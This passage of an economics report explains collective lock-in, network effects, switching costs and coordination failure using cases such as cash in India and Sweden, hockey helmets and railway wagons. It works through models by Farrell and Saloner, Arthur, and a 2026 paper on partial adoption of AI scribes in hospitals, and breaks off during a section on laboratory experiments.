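# Why populations stay in old arrangements: collective lock-in, the cost of opting out, and transitions to advanced AI

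## What keeps a population in an old arrangement

A group is in collective lock-in when its members cannot leave a shared technology, rule or institution one at a time without loss, even if a better one exists. Economists have done most of the research on it, with help from historians and sociologists. They study it because groups often keep an old arrangement even though many of their members would gain from a new one, and because once most people have moved, those who remain may find that they lose too much by staying. In this report, the legacy arrangement is whatever a population already uses when an alternative becomes available, and the adoption share is the fraction of the population that has moved to the alternative. An early mover is someone who switches before most others do, and a holdout is someone who still hasn't switched after most others have.

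A new means of payment is of little use to shops until customers carry it, or to customers until shops accept it. On 8 November 2016 the Indian government voided, without warning, the two largest banknotes, which made up 86.4% of the cash in circulation. Cash was scarce for about two months and then returned. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) followed the shops that used India's leading mobile wallet, an app that moves money from a customer's bank account to the shop's. Joining required only a bank account and a phone, and the wallet had no usage fees, so most shops could have joined earlier. Shops joined during the shortage and kept using the wallet after it ended. In the districts where cash had been scarcest, new shops continued to join at a faster rate than before the shortage. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption would have been about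 45% lower if the wallet's value to one shop had not depended on its use by others.

Sweden has nearly completed the same transition. In a 2025 survey for *Payments Report 2026*, the yearly review by Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, 5% of respondents had paid cash for their last purchase in a shop, down from 40% fifteen years earlier. Yet almost half thought the decline of cash was a bad thing, and about a third of those who had wanted to pay cash had found a shop that would not take it. Some of the regret is probably more about power cuts and war than everyday shopping, and seven in ten households believe they could manage without cash. Even so, the regret is widespread given how few people now use cash.

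### Four mechanisms

A coordination failure exists when everyone would gain from moving together but nobody gains from moving alone. It stems from a network effect, meaning that the gain from adopting something, compared with not adopting it, rises as more others adopt it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described people who remain at the worse of two stable outcomes because each is unwilling to go first without confidence that enough others will follow. Even if they all know that the alternative is better, and know that the others know it, they may have no assurance about who will move and when. This produces excess inertia, in which a population stays in the legacy arrangement although a joint move would leave its members better off. Talking may solve the problem when the choice is still new. Coordination is harder when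 people disagree about which new arrangement to move to, and Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, point out that they often will, because each has a history with a different one.

A population's arrangement may be path dependent, meaning that it depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the example of the standard railway gauge, which the engineer George Stephenson carried over from the coal tramways where he had learned his trade. Track and wheels wear out at different times, and a railway replaces each to fit the other, so the gauge has persisted even though none of Stephenson's equipment is still in use. Path dependence does not by itself make an outcome bad, but it does mean that we can't presume an arrangement is good because it is common.

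Some people stay because leaving would mean losing an access right, which is a right to use a resource or service that depends on belonging to a particular arrangement. A villager who would lose his claim to a field by moving to the city has a reason to stay, however good the city is. Similar rights helped keep small, antiquated coal wagons on British railways until the mid-twentieth century. Collieries and other owners had a legal claim to have their wagons hauled, so the railways had to take even decrepit ones at set rates or pay heavy compensation. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The railways also faced a coordination problem, because they would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised both the railways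 and the mines.

Social penalties are the ridicule, suspicion or exclusion that people can face when they depart from what others do. After a stick injured the brain of the Boston hockey player Teddy Green in 1969, *Newsweek* asked why professionals played without helmets. Schelling began his paper with the answers, which included vanity and fear of mockery. One player called it foolish to go without a helmet but said he did so because the other players did. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players voting in secret almost always favoured a rule requiring the helmets they chose not to wear. Such a rule changes what wearing a helmet suggests about a player. As Schelling observed, nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. Social penalties also weaken as more people switch, because a helmet attracts less attention when many players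 wear one. Once most people have switched, the penalties can fall on those who have not.

### Switching costs and habit

Switching costs are often mistaken for collective lock-in. A switching cost is what a person must spend, learn or give up in order to move, whatever others do. A typist learning a new keyboard layout needs the same weeks of practice whether one other person uses it or a billion do, but her chance of finding an office with such a keyboard depends on everyone else. Farrell and Klemperer trace switching costs to a buyer's wish for her own purchases to be compatible over time, and network effects to her wish for compatibility with other people. In practice, the two problems can be told apart by imagining that everyone else has already moved, which would remove a coordination problem but leave a switching cost.

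A lost access right differs from a switching cost such as the time spent practising on a new keyboard. The two can look alike because the leaver bears both whatever others do, but practice uses up real time, while a forfeited right usually passes to somebody else. In the coal-wagon case, the compensation rule made scrapping the wagons more expensive for the railways than for the country as a whole. A legislature can abolish a cost of that sort by changing a rule, but it cannot abolish the weeks of practice.

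Individual status quo bias, the tendency to favor whatever option one already has, can operate even when a choice involves no one else. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave students questionnaires about hypothetical decisions. In one, the student inherits money and chooses among four investments. In another version, the inheritance is already in one of the four, and the costs of changing are negligible. More students chose an investment when it was the one they already held. From the pooled results, Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated that if two options would split a group evenly, making one the status quo would shift the split to 59 to 41 in its favor. With four equally popular options, the status quo option's share would rise from 25% to 38.5%. The bias was weaker when a student had a strong preference.

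Such a bias can make a coordination problem worse, because it gives each member one more reason to wait, but the two have different remedies. A new default may be enough to move a person who keeps the old arrangement out of habit. A shopkeeper whose customers carry only cash will sensibly change the default back if she alone is given the new one.

### One curve, two worlds

A small invented example makes the structure exact. Let x be the adoption share, from 0 (nobody has moved) to 1 (everybody has), and suppose that all members have the same payoffs. The gain from moving rather than staying is

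gain(x) = −4 + 10x.

The gain from moving is zero at x = 0.4. This is the tipping threshold, the adoption share below which a typical member does better to stay and above which they do better to move. A population has no tendency to leave either of two resting points, one where nobody has moved and one where everybody has. An early mover, at x near 0, loses 4, and a holdout, at x near 1, forgoes 6. The same gain line can explain both why the first shopkeeper is reluctant to move and why the last cash customer is worse off for staying.

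A pure switching cost, by contrast, is the same whatever other people do. Adding one of 2 per person would lower the whole line by 2, raise the threshold to 60%, and reduce what a holdout forgoes to 4. If switching costs were the only factor, the line would be flat and there would be no threshold.

The line shows only the difference between moving and staying. It doesn't show how well off anybody is, which matters a great deal. Suppose that in world A, staying is always worth 5 and moving is worth 1 + 10x, while in world B, staying is worth 5 − 8x and moving is worth 1 + 2x. In both worlds, the value of moving minus the value of staying is −4 + 10x.

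| Adoption share | Gain from moving | World A: stay | World A: move | World B: stay | World B: move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | −2 | 5 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 3 | 5 | 8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 6 | 5 | 11 | −3 | 3 |

In world A, a full move raises everyone from 5 to 11, so a population that stays put is suffering from excess inertia. In world B, a full move lowers everyone from 5 to 3, and movers never get back to 5 however many people join them. Yet once more than 40% have moved, each person in world B does better by moving than by staying, because holdouts fare even worse, and the last one ends with −3. The individual gain from moving is the same in both worlds at every adoption share, so people have the same reasons to act and will hesitate or rush at the same points. An observer who records only who moved and when therefore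 cannot tell the two worlds apart.

The two worlds differ in what happens to those who stay. Non-user harm is the loss a person suffers from not using something because others use it. If h is the size of that loss when everyone else has moved, staying pays 5 − hx and moving pays 1 + (10 − h)x. The gain from moving is still 10x − 4, whatever the value of h, and a full move leaves each person with 11 − h. World A has h = 0 and world B has h = 8. A full move makes everyone better off if h is below 6, the amount a lone holdout forgoes by staying. With h = 3, for example, everyone would go from 5 to 8 despite the harm to those who stay, so it would be a mistake to condemn a new arrangement merely because it makes the old one worse. Schelling made the general point in 1973 that a full move is better than no move if the payoffs to both choices rise as more people move, but that either may be better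 if one payoff rises and the other falls.

World B resembles some real markets. Nagler (2010), in *Negative Externalities, Competition, and Consumer Choice*, showed that a choice creates a network effect when it does more harm to people who don't make it than to those who do. Heavy cars that endanger the drivers of light ones would be an example, since the more heavy cars there are on the road, the stronger the reason to buy one. People are in a product market trap when they use a product they would prefer did not exist, because going without it while others use it is worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found such a trap among college students who use TikTok and Instagram.

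### The way back

Suppose everyone in world B has moved and regrets it. The first person to return would get −3 instead of 3, a loss of 6, whereas the first person to leave lost only 4. Returning would not make a person better off until the adoption share fell below 40%, so more than 60% of the population would have to go back together, compared with the little over 40% that was enough to bring about the original move.

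That assumes the old arrangement has not deteriorated. If neglect has lowered its payoff by 1, the threshold falls to 30%, and more than 70% must return together to reach a payoff of 4. If neglect has lowered its payoff by 3, even a unanimous return would give each person only 2, which is less than the 3 they have now. Returning would then be a mistake, even though the original move was also one, unless somebody first pays to restore the old arrangement.

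A Swede who prefers cash could not have brought about the country's recent measures to support it by carrying more of it. For several years a single company transported banknotes across the whole country. In 2025 Bankomat, the cash machine operator jointly owned by the banks, took over its own transport. Between May and September, up to 30% of its machines were at times out of service, and the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, found that working alternatives were lacking. The Riksbank has since opened two new cash offices. In 2026 the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, voted to require food shops and chemists, with some exceptions, to accept cash at staffed checkouts from 1 July. The Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* sets out the terms.

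### Coordination failure and social dilemma

World B differs from a social dilemma, though the two are easy to confuse. In a social dilemma, each person gains by adopting something whatever others do, yet all would be better off if nobody adopted it. In world B, the first person to move loses by it. World B would become a social dilemma if the payoff for staying remained 5 − 8x but the payoff for moving were 6 − 3x. The gain from moving would then be 1 + 5x, which is positive at every adoption share x, so everyone would move without any push and each person's payoff would fall from 5 to 3. There would be no threshold to cross. Once everyone has moved, the two cases look alike, since a lone holdout gets −3 and everybody else gets 3.

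The two situations need different remedies. In world B, people only need to expect one another to stay, because nobody who expects that wants to move. In the dilemma, a person who is certain that everyone else will stay still gains 1 by moving, so a promise to stay will not hold without enforcement. Schelling thought the distinction between situations that need enforcement and those that don't was more important than the much-studied prisoner's dilemma, which he treated as one special case of the first kind.

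Hockey players' reluctance to wear helmets could have been a coordination failure or something else. If they went without helmets because they feared ridicule, it was a coordination failure, and a league could require helmets for a few seasons, then repeal the rule, and players would keep wearing them. But many players also believed that helmets made them less effective. If going without a helmet gives a player an edge whatever his opponents wear, and he values that edge above his own safety, he will stop wearing one once the rule is repealed. One would expect players to vote for the rule in both cases.

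### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can prove that, with certain payoffs, a population of sensible, well-informed people may stay in an arrangement that none of them wants, but they can't prove that any actual population has those payoffs. Schelling called the points where his model settles only potential equilibria, because his curves leave out the order in which people choose, what they know of one another, and how they bargain.

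Laboratory experimenters set the payoffs, so unlike researchers outside the laboratory, they know which arrangement is better. But the stakes are small and the history is short. Samuelson and Zeckhauser conceded that their questionnaires could not establish how much status quo bias matters in real decisions, so they also studied the health plan and pension choices of university staff. Historical cases have real stakes and long histories, but each happened once, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the alternative. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis could therefore challenge many claims of lock-in by asking whether anyone could have corrected the outcome for less than the correction was worth. Puffert discusses this question at length. It is hard to answer because the records seldom contain either the cost or the benefit.

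Shops in one town may adopt a wallet together because they influence one another or because they are alike. A natural experiment, in which an outside event affects comparable people unequally, can separate the two explanations. Crouzet and colleagues used the uneven spread of the bank branches that handed out new notes, and each district's distance from cities where the wallet was already common. Their result is good evidence that the line slopes upward, but not that Indian shopkeepers live in world A, and they expressly decline to conclude that voiding the banknotes did the country any net good. Field studies of social penalties usually observe mockery or exclusion while few people have moved, so whether it would fade at 60% adoption is a guess.

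Only surveys and priced choices provide evidence about the levels. Surveys can record whether people regret a change, as the Riksbank's do, though respondents give up nothing by saying so. A priced choice measures what people would pay, or accept, for everyone, including themselves, to lose access at once, which bears directly on whether they are in world A or world B. Priced choices have limits too. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), students put a price on four weeks without a platform on one campus while the rest of the world kept using it, which differs from a world in which nobody had ever built it.

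## Theoretical models: why nobody moves first

In the 1980s economists began to model how a population reaches its resting point, which Schelling's curves leave out. They found how sensible people could end up with a worse arrangement than necessary, and conditions under which this could not happen. In world A of the earlier example, where a full move raises everyone from 5 to 11, everyone moves if people choose in turn.

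### When everyone knows what everyone wants

Suppose ten people in world A choose one after another, in an order they all know. Each can see what the earlier ones did, and nobody can undo a move. If the first nine have moved, the tenth gets 11 for moving and 5 for staying, so she moves. If the first eight have moved, the ninth knows that the tenth will follow her, so she can count on 11 as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier person, back to the first, who moves because she knows that the other nine will follow.

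Game theorists call this backward induction. In *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner used it to study whether the benefits of a common standard could trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this cannot happen if all the firms have complete information and the same preferences. Choosing in turn also prevents a harmful move in world B, where everyone would drop from 5 to 3 if all moved. Everyone there gets 5 if all stay, and nobody can do better. The tenth person therefore stays if the others have, the ninth stays knowing this, and so on back to the first.

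So a network effect produces excess inertia only if something also breaks the chain of reasoning. If all ten must choose at the same moment, for instance, each may stay because she expects the others to. Farrell and Klemperer accept that choosing in turn removes the starkest traps, but only for someone who believes in long chains of backward induction. The first of ten has to believe that the second will reason correctly, that the second believes the same of the third, and so on. That is hard to believe even of nine colleagues, and harder still of ten thousand strangers. Farrell and Klemperer add that when people disagree about which arrangement is best, choosing in turn gives the early choosers more influence than the late ones.

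### Bandwagons

Farrell and Saloner then supposed that each firm knows its own preferences but not its rival's. Two firms share an old standard, and each has two chances to switch to a new one but cannot switch back. Some firms would like the new standard enough to switch alone. Others would refuse it even if the rival had already switched. Most would prefer the new standard only if the rival also switched.

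An example with invented numbers shows what the firms in between will do. Suppose sharing a standard is worth 2 to each of two firms, and let t be how much more a firm values the new standard than the old one, apart from compatibility. Each firm knows its own t, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5. If both stay with the old standard, each gets 2. If both switch, each gets its own t plus 2. A firm alone on the new standard gets t, and a firm alone on the old one gets 0.

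A firm gains from a joint move if its t is above zero. It will follow a rival that has already switched if its t is above −2, because sharing a standard it dislikes is better than being alone on the old one. Whether it should go first depends on what the rival would do. If the rival was about to lead anyway, going first makes no difference. If the rival would only have followed, going first gains the firm t. If the rival will never move, the firm ends up alone on the new standard and gets t instead of 2.

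In this example, the best policy for both firms is to lead if t is above 1, to wait and follow if t is between −2 and 1, and to stay whatever happens if t is below −2. Farrell and Saloner call this kind of plan a bandwagon strategy. A moderately keen firm will follow its rival but will not move first. A firm with t = 0.5, for example, has a 30% chance of facing a follower, in which case leading gains 0.5, and a 30% chance of facing a rival that will never move, in which case leading loses 1.5. It would lose 0.3 on average by going first, so it waits.

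Suppose that both firms have t = 0.5. Each would gain from a joint move and would follow the other at once, but both wait because neither can rule out that the other would refuse to follow. At the second date, each has learned only that the other was not keen enough to lead, which makes going first even less attractive. The result is excess inertia, even though both firms reason well. If no firm ever had a t below −2, there would be no risk of being stranded, and every firm with a positive t would lead.

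In this example, both firms would gain from moving in a quarter of all possible pairs, and they fail to move in one in 25 of those. These rates depend on the numbers chosen. The firms can also move when they would do better, taken together, to stay. A firm with t = 1.5 will lead, and a rival with t = −1.8 will follow to avoid being left alone. The first gains 1.5 and the second loses 1.8, for a combined loss of 0.3.

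Here the firms are unsure about each other. People can also be unsure whether they would gain from a change. For example, a reform might benefit most voters even though no voter can tell whether she will be among the winners.

### What talking can fix

Suppose that, before the first date, each firm announces whether it favours a move. The announcements aren't binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. Two firms with t = 0.5 will both say yes, and then both switch. Neither has a reason to lie, because a firm wants a joint move exactly when its t is above zero. The announcements therefore remove every case in which both firms would gain from moving but both wait.

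Talking does not help when the firms disagree, and Farrell and Saloner found that it can even make matters worse. Without talk, a firm with t = 1.1 would lead. If it hears its rival say no, it learns that the rival's t is below zero, and the chance that the rival will never follow rises from 30% to 60%. Leading is then worthwhile only if the firm's own t is above 1.2, so it doesn't switch. But if the rival's t is −0.5, the rival would have followed, and the two firms would have gained a combined 0.6.

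Such a pair lacks a way to share the gain. The firm with t = 1.1 could pay its rival 0.8 to switch, and both would be better off. But the payment needs a contract, and the reluctant firm has an incentive to exaggerate its reluctance so that it gets a larger payment. Two firms might manage to agree, but a large population usually can't unless some organisation bargains on its behalf.

### When people can only move one at a time

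Even when people know one another's preferences, they often cannot switch at the same time. They replace a machine when it wears out or a contract when it expires, and anyone who switches early is incompatible with everyone else until they switch too. Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied this interval in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. In one version of their model, two users of an old technology each get chances to switch at random times, and each time they can switch or wait for the next chance. The new technology is better for both once they share it, so if one switches, the other will follow.

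The result depends on which user suffers more between the two switches. In the following example, the users look five years ahead, and the second user gets a chance to switch two years after the first does. The numbers are invented, and a fixed delay replaces the model's random one.

| | Exposed leader | Exposed follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the old technology, per year | 5 | 5 |
| Both on the new technology, per year | 7 | 6 |
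| Leader in the two years between, per year | 1 | 4 |
| Follower in the two years between, per year | 4 | 1 |
| Leader's net gain over five years | −2 | +1 |
| Follower's net gain over five years | +4 | −5 |
| Combined net gain | +2 | −4 |
| What happens | Nobody moves | Both move |

In the first column, a move would be worth 2 to the pair, but whoever moved first would lose 2, so each prefers to wait for the other. Both have all the information they need, and talking would not help. The first mover bears nearly all the losses from the temporary incompatibility, while the follower gets most of the benefit.

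The second column shows the opposite error, which Farrell and Saloner call excess momentum. The leader gains 1 by switching and ignores the user left behind, who loses 5 by spending two years on an abandoned technology before having to follow. Together they lose 4. The loss of 5 is a non-user harm, and it gives each user a reason to hurry.

In another version of the model, new users arrive steadily. People who bought the old technology before the new one appeared form its installed base and cannot switch. The first newcomers to choose the new technology join a network with few users, which discourages them from choosing it. Their choice also strands the installed base, but they have no reason to take that into account. Adoption can therefore happen too slowly or too readily, depending on how large the installed base is and how fast new users arrive.

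Sellers can exploit this. When a firm announces a product before launch, some buyers wait for it and then join its network, which leaves the old technology with a smaller base than it would have had. Farrell and Saloner showed that an announcement can turn a market in which nobody adopts the new technology into one in which everybody does, and that society may be worse off as a result. Earlier writers had seen little harm in such announcements, because the firm stakes its reputation on them and customers still make the final choice. The owner of the old technology can also cut its price until its base is too large for an entrant to overcome, then raise the price again. Neither tactic is always harmful, and an outsider can't tell from a low price alone whether it is attracting users to the better technology or keeping them from it.

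### Two new technologies and a queue in random order

Unlike Farrell and Saloner's users, who have an old network to leave, the people in the economist Brian Arthur's model have old equipment that is wearing out anyway and must choose between two new technologies. Arthur (1983) described the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and it became widely known through his 1989 article in the *Economic Journal*, "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events". Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four other journals had rejected the paper over six years, partly because rising returns seemed too esoteric to count as economics.

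Buyers arrive one at a time, and each must choose technology A or technology B on arrival and keep it. Half are R-users, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-users, who naturally prefer B. Each technology improves as more people use it, because experience makes later versions cheaper or more reliable. The payoff therefore also depends on nA and nB, the numbers of earlier buyers who chose A and B. The table gives Arthur's payoffs in his symbols, with illustrative numbers added.

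| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-user | aR + r·nA = 10 + 0.4·nA | bR + r·nB = 7 + 0.4·nB |
| S-user | aS + s·nA = 6 + 0.4·nA | bS + s·nB = 7 + 0.4·nB |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up by one when an R-user arrives and down by one when an S-user does. But an S-user will choose A once its lead exceeds (bS − aS)/s, which is 2.5 here. If the first three buyers are all R-users, an S-user who comes next gets 7.2 from A and 7 from B, and chooses A. That increases A's lead, so every later buyer chooses A too. Likewise, R-users choose B once its lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r, which is 7.5, and every later buyer then chooses B.

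A's lead is a random walk between two barriers, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses until he either goes broke or reaches a target. With rising returns, the walk always hits one of the barriers eventually. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the 1989 version, works through the mathematics. In the example, A needs a lead of three and B a lead of eight, so A wins with probability 8/11, about 73%. On average the contest is decided after 24 buyers, no matter how many come later.

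In the other 27% of histories the market goes to B, which is worse overall. R-users prefer A by 3 and S-users prefer B by only 1, so if everyone is going to use the same technology, it should be A. Nobody has made a mistake, and an observer who knew every number in the table could not have predicted the winner without also knowing the order of the queue. Arthur calls whatever determines that order "historical small events", meaning events the observer doesn't know about, which don't have to be random in any deeper sense.

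The order in which buyers choose matters only if returns rise with use. When returns are constant, everybody follows their own taste and the market splits about evenly. When returns fall, as with hydroelectric power once the good dam sites are gone, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive and buyers drift back to the other one. The split is again even, and early accidents have no lasting effect. With rising returns, early accidents decide the result, and a small subsidy soon becomes too small to change it. Once A is 100 buyers ahead, an S-user, who likes B better, would need a payment of more than 39 to choose B.

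### The assumptions behind Arthur's result

Arthur lists several assumptions he made for simplicity. The most important is that a buyer's payoff depends only on what earlier buyers did. The design a buyer gets is fixed when he chooses it, so later buyers don't affect him. Arthur's lock-in therefore differs from the standoff in Farrell and Saloner, because no buyer is waiting for another to move. Newcomers keep choosing the leading technology because the other never gets the use that would have improved it.

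A simpler case shows who loses. Suppose all buyers are of one type, and each earlier user of a technology makes it more valuable to the next buyer. A is worth 8 plus 0.1 per earlier user, and B is worth 5 plus 0.2. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after him. After 100 buyers, A is worth 18 to the next one. B would be worth 25 to him if the same number had used it, but it is worth 5 because nobody has. The first thirty buyers were right to prefer A even in hindsight, and they would have had to accept a poorer technology for later buyers to have a better one.

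Buyers who look ahead do not necessarily escape lock-in. If they care about future users as well as past ones, as they would when choosing a standard, a buyer who expects A to win has a reason to join it before its lead alone would justify doing so. Arthur thought that expectations based on very little could then fulfil themselves, making the market more unstable. Arthur's buyers also cannot wait, because their old machines have died, and he left open what would happen if they could. A buyer able to wait would presumably prefer that others do the early experimenting, and if enough buyers waited, neither technology would improve.

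Another assumption is that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. Suppose instead that a firm owns B in the example with one type of buyer. It could pay the first buyer a little over 3 to take B, the second a little over 2.8, and so on. After fifteen buyers, B would be worth as much as an unused A, and the firm would have spent about 24 on subsidies. By the hundredth buyer, B would be worth about 17 more than an unused A, and the firm could charge for the difference. An owner of A might offer subsidies too, but a hundred buyers get a total of 1,490 from B and only 1,295 from A, so the owner of B can afford to bid more.

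Farrell and Klemperer agree that competition of this kind can cancel the advantage of whichever technology appeals to early buyers, as long as a technology's later superiority makes its owner willing to charge less at the start. The mechanism fails if the better technology has no owner, or if its owner cannot borrow against profits that are years away. It may also fail if buyers doubt that the owner will last. Most of the lock-in cases that worry people involve rules, customs or open standards, which usually have no owner.

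Liebowitz and Margolis extend the objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, pointing out that some outcomes are regrettable only in hindsight, because nobody could have known better at the time. They count an outcome as a market failure only if people could feasibly have avoided it with the knowledge they had. They argue that a theorist must restrict prices, institutions or foresight to produce such a failure in a model, and that people who stand to lose from these restrictions will look for ways around them.

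Their argument does show that Arthur's result depends on there being no sponsor. Whether sponsors usually emerge in actual markets is a historical question that historians and economists still dispute. But calling an outcome inefficient only if it was avoidable can hide a problem. If the difficulty of organising people is counted against the benefits of a move, a population that would gain enormously from moving together but has no way to arrange it is by definition not in an inefficient position, even though it has good reason to want an easier way to organise.

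Arthur considered some possible remedies and found drawbacks in each. One is to give early users a right to compensation from later ones. A narrow right would be easy to get around with a slightly different design, while a broad one, such as a right covering all steam propulsion, would discourage others from exploring the field. A government could also fund experiments with neglected technologies, but it would have to guess which ones deserved them. If it already prefers one technology, it should act early, when a small intervention can still decide the outcome.

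### Doctors who adopt halfway

In all these models a user either adopts or doesn't. In *The partial adoption trap* (2026), Ari Ercole, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, models artificial intelligence in hospitals with a third choice, partial adoption. The paper uses the example of AI scribes, which transcribe a consultation and write up the notes. A doctor who partially adopts one uses it to finish her paperwork sooner but changes nothing else. Full adoption, which Ercole calls genuine, means reorganising the clinic around the tool, for example by seeing more patients. This is worthwhile only if enough colleagues do the same, because otherwise the booking system and support staff still follow the old timetable.

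Let xG be the fraction of doctors who adopt fully and xP the fraction who adopt partly. Partial adopters contribute a little to the reorganisation, so the effective adoption level is

e = xG + γ·xP, where γ is less than 1.

The benefit to the whole system is Φ(e). It is close to zero while e is below a threshold e*, reaches half its maximum at e*, and approaches the maximum, B, above it. A full adopter receives a fraction α of that benefit. The payoffs are

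full adoption: bG − c + α·Φ(e)

partial adoption: bP − cP

no adoption: 0.

Here bG and bP are the private benefits, such as time saved, and c and cP are the losses from disruption. Ercole assumes that partial adoption brings the larger private benefit and the smaller loss, and is worthwhile by itself. So every doctor soon adopts the tool at least partially, and the remaining choice is between partial and full adoption. Doctors imitate colleagues who do better than average, so whichever choice currently leaves doctors better off will spread.

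A doctor who goes from partial to full adoption takes on an extra cost of c − cP and gives up a private benefit of bP − bG. With c0 as the starting value of c, everyone adopting fully is a stable outcome if

α·B > (c0 − cP) + (bP − bG).

Everyone adopting partly is also stable if γ is below e*, so that partial adopters alone do not reach the threshold. The tipping point between the two outcomes is the level of full adoption at which a doctor's share of the current benefit, α·Φ(e), equals the right-hand side.

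Suppose that bP = 3, cP = 1, bG = 1 and c0 = 4. A partial adopter gets 2, while the first doctor to adopt fully gets −3, and so gives up 5. If B is 20 and doctors receive half of it, each doctor gets about 7 when all of them adopt fully, and everyone would be better off. With γ = 0.2 and e* = 0.6, the tipping point comes when half of the doctors have adopted fully. Below that, full adopters do worse than their colleagues and go back to using the tool only for their notes.

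Pioneers may also face disapproval from colleagues, which Ercole models as a penalty on full adopters that grows with the number of partial adopters. The penalty is largest for whoever goes first. Ercole therefore recommends moving whole clinical teams at once, so that no dissenters remain within a team.

#### Why doubt about sharing keeps doctors at partial adoption

Doctors decide whether to reorganise their work when the hospital has only promised them a fraction α of the gain, perhaps as time, staff or pay. Once the gain arrives, the hospital can keep more of it than it said it would, though this does some damage to its reputation. In Ercole's model, the amount it is best for the hospital to hold back rises with the size of the gain, so the temptation is greatest where the technology is most valuable.

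Doctors who foresee this discount the promise. If the doctors in the example expect to receive 20% instead of 50%, a full adopter can hope for at most 4 from the system even if every colleague joins in, which is less than the 5 she gives up. There is then no tipping point, so an appeal to act together would achieve nothing. The doubt also persists, because if nobody reorganises there is no gain, and the hospital cannot show that it would have shared one.

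A hospital that expects to deal with its doctors again has more reason to keep its word. Ercole shows that it will do so if β is at least V/(V + κ). Here β is the weight the hospital gives to the next period relative to this one, V is the gain, and κ measures the damage to its reputation from breaking the promise. If V is 20 and κ is 5, β must be at least 0.8. If V rises to 45, β must be at least 0.9. Managers who expect to leave soon will probably have a lower β than that. Ercole's most robust remedy is a contract that fixes α in advance in terms that both sides can check.

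#### The cost that never comes back

Ercole also lets the cost of full adoption, c, change. While effective adoption is above e*, c falls at a constant proportional rate δ, and it does not rise again if adoption later drops. Ercole calls this a cost ratchet. With δ = 0.5 a year, a hospital that stays above the threshold for one year and then relapses would see c fall from 4 to about 2.4. At the next attempt, a full adopter would need 3.4 from the system to break even, instead of 5. A failed attempt can therefore help the next one, but a pilot that never reaches the threshold does not lower the cost.

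Doctors also learn from failure to expect less from the hospital. Repeated attempts improve the prospects only if costs fall fast enough relative to the decline in trust. Ercole gives the exact condition, but it depends on quantities that nobody has yet measured.

The permanence of the ratchet is hard to accept as it stands. Ercole divides the cost into the time a doctor needs to learn the tool, which is small for an AI scribe, and the friction of using it in a clinic that still works the old way. Her skills may well survive a relapse, but the friction is the larger part of the cost, and it should return when the booking system goes back to its old timetable. Ercole argues in defence that people forget the old way of working once a new one has taken hold. That would make relapse awkward, but it would not necessarily keep the cost of the next attempt low. Taken literally, the paper's first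 formula would even return the cost to its starting level after a relapse, but the results use a second formula, in which the cost never rises.

A more important assumption is that partial adopters receive none of the system's benefit. If a reorganised clinic runs more smoothly for everyone who works there, partial adopters will receive some of the benefit without reorganising anything. In the extreme case they receive as much as full adopters do, and the payoff from full adoption is then 5 lower than from partial adoption, however many colleagues have joined. That would be a social dilemma with no tipping point, and people would abandon full adoption as soon as a temporary subsidy for it ended.

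Ercole has not fitted the model to data, and leaves measuring the threshold, the rate at which costs fall and the social effects to later work. The model's most striking claim is that the most valuable technologies are the hardest to adopt fully. This follows largely from Ercole's assumptions that technologies that change a whole system have higher thresholds and disruption costs, and give the individual doctor a smaller share of the gain. Ercole proposes testing the claim by comparing a technology's value to the system with how deeply doctors have adopted it. The usual adoption statistics would not help, because every doctor in the trap uses the tool and a survey would report 100% adoption.

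## Laboratory experiments: when groups switch and when they stay

Laboratory experimenters can set the payoffs, which nobody has measured in Ercole's hospitals, and run the same contest dozens of times. In one well-known experiment, groups never got stuck on the worse of two platforms, but in another, about half the groups kept a norm that nearly all their members would have been better off without. The results probably differ mainly because the experiments differ in how many people must move before others want to follow.

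### Sixty contests between two platforms

"The Quest for QWERTY", a 2009 paper by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, is named after the standard keyboard layout, which economists often cite as an inferior design that won because it came first. According to a 2010 summary by HKUST, Hossain's university in Hong Kong, eighty people took part in groups of four. Each contest involved two platforms. Only one was available for the first third of the contest, and in most contests it was the worse one. After that, participants could choose between them.

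Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reran the experiment in Norway with the original software and instructions. Each contest had 15 rounds. Everyone had to use the same platform for the first five rounds, then each person chose a platform in each of the remaining ten. Each of the eighty participants played three contests, with a newly drawn group each time, for a total of sixty contests.

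Each group had four players, whom we can think of as two buyers and two sellers. A seller earns more when more buyers are on her platform and less when the other seller is there too, and the same holds for buyers with the roles reversed. The table shows what a player earns per round, after paying the platform's fee, in one of Hossain and Morgan's two games. "Rival" means the other player of the same type.

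| Players of the other type on my platform | A, without my rival | A, with my rival | B, without my rival | B, with my rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

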